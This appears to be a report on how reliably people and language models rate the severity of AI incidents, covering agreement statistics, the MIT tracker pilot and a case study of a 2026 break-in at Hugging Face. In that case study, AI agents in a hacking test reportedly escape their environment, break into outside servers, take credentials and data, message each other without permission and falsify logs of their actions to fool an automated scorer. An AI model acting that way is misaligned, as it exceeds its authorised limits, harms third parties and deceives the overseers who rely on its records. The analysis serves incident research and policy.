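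$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of incidents that one rater put at level *i* and the other at level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater used each level. A disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

Suppose rater A puts four incidents at level 1, three at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. The table compares three possible sets of ratings from rater B.

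| How rater B differs from rater A | Same level | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident moves from 1 to 2, and one from 2 to 3 | 8 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| One incident moves from 1 to 4 | 9 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Every incident is one level higher | 0 of 10 | −0.25 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the raters never choose the same level, and B puts three incidents at level 4 or higher where A puts one. Yet the weighted kappa is 0.67, which is usually called "substantial" agreement. Weighted kappa depends heavily on whether raters put incidents in the same order. Anyone who reports it should also report the share of exact matches and whether one rater is consistently stricter.

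The squared distances also treat the steps on a severity scale as equal, though they may not be. On the scale from MIT's expert survey, the step from 2 to 3 is the difference between an injury and a death, but a disagreement between 2 and 3 counts the same as one between 1 and 2.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered or unordered categories.

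Conventions for interpreting these numbers differ. On the widely used bands for kappa, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Under Krippendorff's stricter rule, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. A value of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on the kappa bands but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule.

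### The MIT pilot

The most direct test of severity ratings for AI incidents is a June 2026 pilot study of the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The MIT AI Risk Initiative picked ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of the seven domains in MIT's risk taxonomy and another from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's language model and had to ignore anything else they knew about the events. For each incident, they rated severity in ten harm categories, chose a risk level under the EU AI Act, and classified the cause, risk domain and subdomain.

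The reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which rates the type of system from minimal to unacceptable risk, not how bad the event was. The Initiative attributes the disagreement to the reviewers' different experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that require judgement.

The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. The Initiative tested eight language models against these labels: Claude Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using), three newer Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Several matched or beat the human figure of 0.31 on severity without any changes to their instructions. On the EU risk level, four of the eight had a negative weighted kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than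 chance would predict.

To fix this, the Initiative had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The Initiative tested each one alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on all five taxonomies. The Initiative concluded that language models are a viable way to scale up the tracker.

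The pilot's ten incidents are enough to expose a gross failure, such as models misunderstanding the EU categories. They also show that severity needs better definitions, since two informed people with the same reports and instructions often chose different levels. But ten incidents are too few to rank the models. For the EU risk level, domain and subdomain, each rater gave only one answer per incident, so changing one answer moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points. If two raters agree on 8 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 44% to 97%. If they agreed on 80 of 100, it would run from about 71% to 87%. The Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

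The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, ten for each incident, but these contain less information than 100 separate incidents would. In the hospital case, for example, suppose one rater has read the journalist's story and gives the injured patient's case a 2 for physical harm and a 3 for financial loss. Another has read only the provider's statement and enters 1 for both. Both enter 1 for the other eight original categories, so they agree on eight of ten ratings but disagree on the only two that describe what happened to her.

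The design may also make the models look better than they are. The human figure is the agreement between two reviewers, while each model's figure is its agreement with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion. Those labels probably contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first ratings, so they are easier to match. A fairer test would compare each model with each reviewer's original ratings.

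The Initiative also revised the prompt using the same ten incidents it then used to measure the improvement. It tested many combinations of model and wording, some of which would do well by luck. It acknowledges the first problem and plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents in a larger study. Until then, the improved result shows that the new prompt fits those ten incidents, but it is weak evidence of how well the prompt would rate the other 1,600 or so.

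### Other tests on AI incidents

An earlier check of the same tracker gave a more favorable figure. In April 2025, Mylius reported spot checks suggesting that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones. A few incidents had much wider gaps, some because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

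The tracker still used its 0 to 10 scale at the time, so an error of one or two points was smaller than it would be on today's five levels. Mylius gave no sample size and called the investigation preliminary. The 20% figure is also not corrected for chance agreement. When most ratings belong at the bottom of the scale, a model could match people on 80% of them mostly by choosing the bottom level.

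Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor, and two team members independently coded each one. For a random sample of 150, they calculated agreement before the coders discussed anything. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking cases where the reports didn't confirm harm but a bad outcome was plausible. That judgement, which is similar to rating a near miss, was the least reliable of the three, although alpha and kappa aren't strictly comparable.

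The coders didn't grade severity, so the study doesn't measure how well raters agree on it. It does show that raters can disagree earlier, about which type of harm occurred. In one case, a school's AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as a loss of autonomy because the student had no bodily injury. A rater who saw it as psychological harm would grade it on a different part of the MIT scale.

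The data for another test of agreement may already be public. For its 2023 taxonomy, CSET had two annotators classify every incident independently, and the AI Incident Database publishes individual annotators' work separately, for example under *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. None of these pages includes an agreement figure, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the annotators' classifications. Paeth and colleagues describe how CSET reduced the variation between annotators but don't quantify it.

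A researcher could download the classifications and calculate how often two annotators chose the same harm level (event, near miss or issue) and the same number of injuries. But CSET's annotations went through peer review and quality control before publication, so if annotators corrected their entries at that stage, agreement would be higher in the published versions than in the originals.

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three coders' tags for 16 incidents overlapped by 71% on average. The coders disagreed most about harm, partly because two had much less background in the subject than the third.

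In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four people rated the harmfulness of prompts. One rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, and alpha for the severity questions was only 0.43 to 0.56. But the raters ranked the harm categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so they disagreed about how bad the whole set was. A database can correct for this kind of difference fairly easily by having every rater score the same few incidents to see who is strict. A harder problem is that each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience of disability.

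### Security flaws and hospital errors

One might expect raters in older fields to agree better, since they have had decades to refine their scales. They often don't.

Software companies score security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity band from "none" to "critical". For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, to score four common flaws each.

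The participants disagreed about basic questions, and one compared people's opinions to coin tosses. Some flaws let an attacker plant code in a web page that runs whenever somebody visits. Officially, this attack requires an action by the user because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% gave that answer. When asked whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, about 60% said no and 40% said yes for every flaw tested.

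Nine months later, 59 of the raters scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so the raters were failing to reproduce their own judgements rather than becoming stricter.

CVSS also shows that a formula doesn't always keep a rater's overall judgement out of the score. One participant deliberately gave an answer that didn't fit the flaw, to lower the score to what they thought it should be. Raters of AI incidents could do the same when they classify harm as direct or indirect, or when they choose a category.

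Raters in medicine also disagree, on a scale much closer to those for AI incidents. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 Korean nurses to rate nine hospital errors on a seven-level scale, from a hazard that reached nobody to an error that may have contributed to a death. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.21. When staff mislabelled a patient's specimen, 110 nurses chose "moderate harm", 66 chose "severe harm" and 103 chose the top level, "sentinel event".

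The name "sentinel event" may have caused some of the confusion. The survey reserved that level for errors that may have contributed to a death, but 203 nurses also chose it for surgery on the wrong part of the body. Hospitals commonly use the term for any grave error of that kind, so many nurses may have followed the familiar meaning instead of the survey's definition. "Serious incident" could cause the same problem, since the OECD and the EU AI Act define it differently.

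Results from other medical studies vary. Lee and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used a similar American scale and found agreement of 0.45 among safety managers and 0.48 among less experienced staff. AHRQ PSNet (2015), a US government digest of patient-safety research, summarises another study in which nurses agreed relatively poorly on severity. But in *Getting the whole story*, a study of patients' complaints and staff reports, two researchers reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 on the level of harm in 101 patient reports. They excluded reports with too little information and counted every near miss as "no harm", so they had fewer difficult decisions to make. The choice of statistic also explains part of the gap, because a weighted kappa is usually higher than an unweighted one on the same ratings.

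Against this background, the 0.31 in MIT's pilot is unsurprising. A severity scale for AI incidents would be doing well if it reached 0.6.

### What improves agreement

There is a little evidence for numerical anchors, such as a number of deaths or an amount of money for each level, since Mylius found fewer discrepancies in quantitative categories. But an anchor helps only when the report contains the number. The Korean nurses also rated how long the harm lasted, with one year as the line between "temporary" and "permanent". Agreement rose only to 0.28, even though there were just three options. The line was clear, but the nurses often couldn't tell from the scenarios which side of it a patient would be on, and 146 of them answered "unknown" for a drug given by the wrong route.

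Clearer wording seems to help more. *HarmPot* (2024) studied whether social media posts could lead to harm offline. Agreement on the size of the potential harm rose from 0.25 to 0.53 in the next round, after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added missing ones and rewrote the guidelines. Some of the increase may have come from the annotators' practice. The researchers stopped there because they considered some disagreement about harm genuine, and they decided to publish every annotator's ratings separately.

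The evidence that training helps is fairly weak. Almost all the Korean nurses had received patient-safety training, though only 63% had been taught how to grade incidents. McFadzean and colleagues trained their GPs with example scenarios based on real cases, and kappa was still 0.12. In the CVSS study, neither years of experience nor an official training course was associated with better answers, though only about a dozen participants had taken the course.

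Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who knew how it resolves awkward cases. About 30% had never read it. Practice cases for AI incidents would therefore probably work best as a reference that raters keep open while they work, with the right level for each case and the reason. The hospital case could be included, with a ruling on whether harm that came about through a nurse's decision counts as direct.

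Double rating is the most dependable remedy, because independent errors partly cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* raters:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Weighted kappa is close enough to *r* for a rough estimate. Starting from the pilot's 0.31, the formula gives:

| Independent raters per incident | Reliability of their average |
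|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.80 |

If nine people rated each of the tracker's 1,600 incidents in 13 harm categories, they would have to give 187,200 ratings. If better definitions first raised agreement between two raters to 0.63, as in the study of patients' complaints, three raters would be enough instead of nine. The formula applies to averages, which are doubtful on an ordinal scale. A database would do better to publish the median, and might then need slightly more raters.

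When two raters disagree, a third often decides, which can give that person a lot of influence. In *DisaBench*, two raters agreed on 382 cases and rated about 67 of them (17.5%) harmful. A fifth person then settled 143 disputes and rated 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. That person's decisions accounted for almost half of the cases rated harmful.

Discussion between raters has a similar weakness. When physicians review hospital records in pairs, talking a case over makes the two agree much more, but different pairs hardly agree any better than before. Each pair settles on its own standard. Discussion still helps catch facts that one rater missed, but high agreement afterward isn't evidence that another team would choose the same severity level. This also applies to the MIT pilot's consensus labels, which come from a single pair. A database should calculate agreement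 from the ratings people gave before they talked, as Jiao and colleagues did.

### Language models as raters

How well language models agree with people depends on the task. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* found that ChatGPT's tags overlapped with human coders' by about 55%, compared with 71% between the humans, and recommended using models only as support. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which sorts the ways organisations respond to AI incidents, a model agreed with each of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.84 and 0.88) more than they agreed with each other (0.76). This design is fairer than the MIT pilot's because it compares the model with individuals. But sorting responses into categories is a different task from grading harm.

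Mengesha and colleagues used a model to estimate the number of harms behind each incident record, and they consider relying on a single run of a single model a limitation. They suggest a stronger test would need at least a second run, a second model and five human raters per topic.

Disagreement among several models can also show which incidents most need human attention. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of security weakness, or mark them as out of scope, and then combined their answers by vote. It treated incidents as ambiguous when the models couldn't agree. A severity database could send such incidents to human editors, along with every incident near an important threshold.

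A model's consistency does not show that it is right or that it agrees with people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its own answers 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the human figure for agreement on severity.

A model that rated every incident 1 would be perfectly consistent. In a more realistic case, the journalist writes that the injured hospital patient "is recovering at home", and a model takes this to mean a minor injury. It will probably enter 1 for physical harm on every run, and it may make the same mistake with every patient who has left hospital. Ten runs that all give a 1 would not be strong evidence for that rating, because each run repeats the same misreading. Human raters would be less consistent,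 but some of them would notice that she can no longer work.

The Initiative also warns that models sometimes invent details and can crowd their ratings into a narrow part of the scale. A model that avoids the extremes might rate the same incident very consistently each time, yet rate a death and a sprain only one level apart.

Adding models helps less than adding people, because models trained on similar text and given the same reports and instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. In the pilot, four models from three companies all did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. The formula for averaging raters assumes independent errors, so three models that agree should count for less than three people who agree.

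The best check on a model is a sample of incidents that now have better evidence than news reports, such as court findings, company logs or medical records. People who have seen that evidence would rate the incidents, and nobody would use the sample to revise the prompt. The database would publish how often the model matched those ratings exactly at each level and whether its errors were too high or too low, and would repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed. This should work reasonably well for deaths, injuries and money. For damage to somebody's dignity or to public trust, there may be no later record that settles the level, and the best available test is agreement with a varied group of people.

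## One real incident rated under every scheme

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, is one of the few AI incidents with better evidence than news reports. Both companies involved published accounts, and three outside researchers read many of the AI agents' transcripts. If raters disagree about how serious it was, missing information can't be the whole reason.

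### What happened and who found out when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on that model executed code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

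That account's narrative mentions full control of one server, but its timeline lists administrator-level or similar access across several clusters of servers. A rater who read only the narrative would think the incident was less severe.

In its first disclosure and later updates, OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents entered four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and only read from two of those accounts. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models that people download.

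| Date in 2026 | Who found out, or told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity knocks out an internal service, but the leaders handling it don't grasp what the agents' messages mean |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
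| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI triggers an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's later timeline confirms that agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers that day.

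Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, checked part of this. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received more than a thousand transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they point out.

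Their work did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. For information about the takeover, a rater has to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it brought in, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

### The CSET and MIT scales

CSET's annotators stopped using their 2021 scale years before this incident, so any rating of the incident on that scale is new. The break-in injured nobody, so the rating depends on the scale's wording for other kinds of harm. A rater could choose "minor" (limited damage to property) or "moderate" (material effects on financial or property interests). Moderate fits better because the agents took credentials and private data from a working business.

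The scale also covers harm that nearly occurred, which could raise the rating. Someone with that much access to Hugging Face might have altered models that people download worldwide, and the result could have been "severe" or worse. But the agents don't seem to have come close to this. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the solutions to their test, and Wijk and colleagues later found that they were mainly trying to learn how a program would score it. Moderate is still the most defensible level.

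These ratings on the MIT scale apply the criteria from MIT's expert survey and are not the tracker's own output. Physical harm is 1, and privacy is 2 because the agents obtained only limited private data. Financial harm is an estimated 2, because investigating and containing the attack almost certainly cost Hugging Face more than $10,000. A cost above $1 million would make it a 3.

That rating also depends on whose losses count. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) describes a two-week halt to the development and testing of OpenAI's advanced models. Two weeks of idle staff and computers could easily cost a company of that size more than $1 million. If the cost of this voluntary precaution counts as a loss from the incident, the rating is at least 3.

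So the highest rating in any category is a 2 or a 3, about the same as for the hospital case. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented" and a "warning shot". The two assessments are compatible because the MIT criteria measure the harm done, while OpenAI was describing what the event revealed about its models.

### The OECD classes and the labels AIM published

Under the OECD's definitions, the break-in was an incident because it caused harm to property, a category that includes financial loss. It probably wasn't a serious incident. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, so even a rater who considered the platform critical infrastructure would struggle to call the disruption irreversible. A country with a low threshold for serious harm to property could still rate it as serious.

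The OECD's news monitor, AIM, has at least twelve related records, including the seven counted earlier. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, before OpenAI had come forward. At least four others cover later or wider events, and one of these, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), combines the break-in with escapes by models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. The records' labels differ, and OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is labelled "hazard".

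| AIM entry | What it covers | Published label | Harm in the software's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The break-in, attacker unknown | Incident | Harm to property and the company's assets |
| 21 July | The break-in by OpenAI's models | Incident | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 28 July | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs | Incident | Harm to property |
| 28 July | Hugging Face and four other platforms | Incident | Security breach |
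| 31 July | Several escapes, with breaches at Hugging Face and Modal | Hazard | No realised harm |
| 19 August | OpenAI's pause | Incident | Security breaches and risks to critical infrastructure |

The hazard label is hard to defend, because the entry's summary mentions breaches at named companies and its harm types include economic and reputational harm. The entry of 21 July has the right label for a doubtful reason, since the software classified Hugging Face as critical infrastructure without a stated reason. The second entry of 28 July adds "human or fundamental rights" to the harm types, perhaps because of the stolen data.

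The entries of 20 and 21 July also have a severity field, set to "AI incident" in both. If the field uses the OECD's five classes, AIM rated the break-in below "serious incident", which agrees with the rating above. Later entries, such as the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, have no severity field, so the OECD may have dropped it that week.

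### California's law and the federal definition

According to GovAI, California officials found that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Checking the law's four reportable events one by one supports that finding, though the break-in comes closer to meeting one of them than the others.

Nobody stole a model's weights. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No catastrophic risk materialised either, except on the loosest reading of that clause.

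The remaining event is deception of the developer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, creating false entries, all on a small scale. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. When the agents reasoned about tampering, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer, never a person. A company could argue that this isn't deceiving the developer, though the scorer was the developer's tool.

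The case for reporting is weaker on risk, because someone would have to show that small falsifications in a test log materially raised the chance of a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the internal model exceeds SB 53's computing threshold, since OpenAI says only that it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The federal definition of a control incident is much easier to apply. The agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and broke the limits OpenAI had set, so this was a control incident, as well as a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance three months later, so OpenAI could not have used it. The unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May might already have been a control incident under the federal definition, which could make the federal count two or more where the AI Incident Database has one.

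### Whether OpenAI had to report to the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. Commentators disagree about whether it had to, for two separate reasons.

Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. The break-in killed or injured nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. The harm to property seems modest, and any infringement of fundamental rights would depend on whether the stolen data included personal information. The attack would surely count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's guidelines, but those aren't binding.

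Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, although that article's subtitle calls the break-in itself reportable and doubts only whether future ones would be. Both descriptions can be right if OpenAI's duty to report depended on the Commission's broad reading of the Act. If a provider or a court rejected that reading, the next break-in could go unreported. On the text of Article 3(49) alone, Fischer and Presta have the better argument. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also treat the law as having left disclosure to the company, and want stronger requirements to share information.

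The other reason is that the Act may not apply to tests at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

Neither position fits the whole incident well, because two models took part. Küsters's argument is strongest for the internal research model, which did most of the damage and was never going on sale. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market in July. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private data into a public dataset, so a lawyer could argue that this part alone had to be reported. That would be a minor breach compared with the rest of the incident, and it might not be "serious"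 even under the Commission's guidelines.

OpenAI's decision to report is poor evidence that it had to. It also sent the Commission a report about a different event, in which its agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the wiki takeover doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's four outcomes. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have reported it anyway because it had signed the EU's code of practice, which states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more.

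The two reports are easy to mix up. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) puts both events into a single AIM entry. Hennis's doubts concern the wiki and apply less strongly to Hugging Face, where the agents broke into a company's servers and took data.

### What the Commission has done

By early December 2026, the European Commission had asked questions but had not opened formal proceedings. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 31 July) reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies. Anthropic was included because its models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, which *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described as its first regulatory move under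 the Act.

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Press accounts often call this an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeated a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Fischer and Presta write that the Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources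 expect formal proceedings to begin in December or January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Proceedings might not settle whether OpenAI had to report. Stanciuc writes that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a different duty that doesn't depend on any definition of a serious incident. The exemption for research could still be an obstacle. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. Timing may also be an issue, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in.

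### Two milder events

Two events show more clearly how the schemes differ. In one, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In the other, Anthropic's test model filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

Entries marked "published" come from an authority or a named publication. The others apply each scheme's wording to the known facts.

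| Scheme | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET 2021 | Moderate | Minor, or moderate if the agent took sensitive data | Negligible |
| MIT survey criteria | Physical 1, privacy 2, financial 2 or 3 | Probably 1 or 2 in each category | 1 in every category |
| OECD classes | Incident. Published by AIM: mostly incident, once hazard | Incident if the breach did any harm, otherwise hazard | Hazard at most |
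| The AI Act's four outcomes | None clearly met. Published: OpenAI reported it, and commentators disagree about the duty | None clearly met | None met |
| California's SB 53 | Published: not reportable, according to state officials | Published: not clearly met, according to Fischer and Presta | Not reportable |
| Federal guidance | Control incident | Control incident | Probably a control incident |

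The federal guidance puts all three events in the same class, because it classifies events by what the agent did, regardless of how much harm followed. California's law also treats them alike, since none of them injured anybody. Only the CSET, MIT and OECD schemes separate the visa applications from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI deserves criticism for taking a month to report the Medicare breach, but the delay justifies a higher severity rating only if it led to more harm, because the agent or somebody else used the access in the meantime.

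### Facts, definitions and judgement

Two raters can find the source of a disagreement by asking what would end it. The dispute is about facts if they would agree given the same evidence, about definitions if they would agree given the same wording, and about judgement if they would still disagree given both.

Several disagreements about the Hugging Face ratings are factual. Once it is decided whose losses count, an invoice would settle whether the financial rating is a 2 or a 3. The AI Incident Database lists attempts to read private messages on Hugging Face's Slack and notes that some of the agents' attempted actions may not have succeeded. Hugging Face's logs could show which did, and that might raise the privacy rating. The Medicare column is the least certain because its ratings also depend on unsettled facts about what the agent could see and copy.

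California's "not reportable" and the federal "control incident" differ because the definitions differ. Both answers are correct, and more evidence about the break-in wouldn't reconcile them. Most of the EU dispute is also about definitions. Küsters and Andrš could agree on every detail of the attack and still disagree about whether the Act covers tests, which only a court or an amendment could settle for good. The one missing fact that might matter is whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time.

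Judgement accounts for less of the variation in these ratings than one might expect. Raters need it to choose between "minor" and "moderate" on the CSET scale, and would need it to decide whether the agents' falsified transcripts "materially" increased a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Two careful people with the same documents could disagree on either question.

Differences in facts, definitions or reasonable opinion don't explain AIM's labels well. The software used the same definitions throughout, and the late July articles described the same break-in, yet the label changed from incident to hazard within three days. This was most likely an error, and a human editor who compared the 31 July entry's label with its summary would probably have caught it.

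## Drawing conclusions from severity data

A reader can catch a wrong severity label by comparing it with the record's summary, but hardly anyone checks the labels behind a yearly total. Serious incidents are rare, so even careful raters can wrongly rate so many lesser incidents as serious that these outnumber the real ones in the total.

### When errors outnumber events

Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly serious. Raters recognise 80% of them (16) and wrongly label 3% of the other 980 (about 29) as serious. They publish 45 incidents as serious, but only about a third of those labels are right. These error rates are plausible, since two raters who made such errors independently would have a Cohen's kappa of about 0.27, similar to the low agreement in MIT's pilot.

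The next year there are another 1,000 incidents, and 20 are serious again, but a new editor or a reworded prompt has raised the mislabelling rate from 3% to 5%.

| | Truly serious | Others mislabelled | Correct "serious" labels | Wrong "serious" labels | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 3% | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| Looser raters, same world | 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Same raters, worse world | 40 | 3% | 32 | 29 | 61 |

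The total rises by 43% with no change in the incidents themselves. If the number of serious incidents had doubled and the raters had stayed the same, the total would have risen by only 34%.

Statisticians can correct for this if they know the error rates. If *q* is the share of incidents labelled serious, *s* the share of serious incidents that raters catch, and *f* the share of other incidents they mislabel, the true share is

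$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the first year this gives (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 20 incidents, the correct number. But an analyst who kept using 3% in the second year would get 45 serious incidents instead of 20. Measuring a 3% error rate to within half a percentage point would require checking about 4,500 incidents that aren't serious, but the MIT tracker holds only about 1,600 incidents in total.

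Having a second person rate only the incidents that the first labelled serious takes much less work. The count then includes only incidents that both label serious. If their errors are independent, that count goes from about 14 in the first year to 15 in the second, so most of the false rise disappears. This method undercounts serious incidents, because both raters label only 13 of the 20 as serious.

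Some conclusions hold even without these checks. If the error rates stay constant, an increase in serious incidents raises the total, although by a smaller proportion. Very large changes are also fairly safe to treat as real. For mislabelling alone to raise the total from 45 to 200, the error rate would have to go from 3% to about 19%, and a check of 100 incidents would reveal that. A change of raters could easily produce a 40% rise, however. Comparisons between two databases are weaker still, because their raters follow different rules and nobody has measured either set of errors.

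### Reporting, use and danger

Even with perfect labels, a count still mixes reporting, use and danger, which multiply together:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

If people use a system three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to do harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harm, the number of reported incidents triples. A reader who saw only that number would think the system was getting more dangerous, even though each use had become safer.

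The share of harms recorded in a database can change a great deal without anybody noticing. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 70% of harms get through each step, 12% reach the database. If 75% get through each step, 18% do, so the count rises by half even though the number of harms is the same. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the US will probably get through all six steps, while harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be detected.

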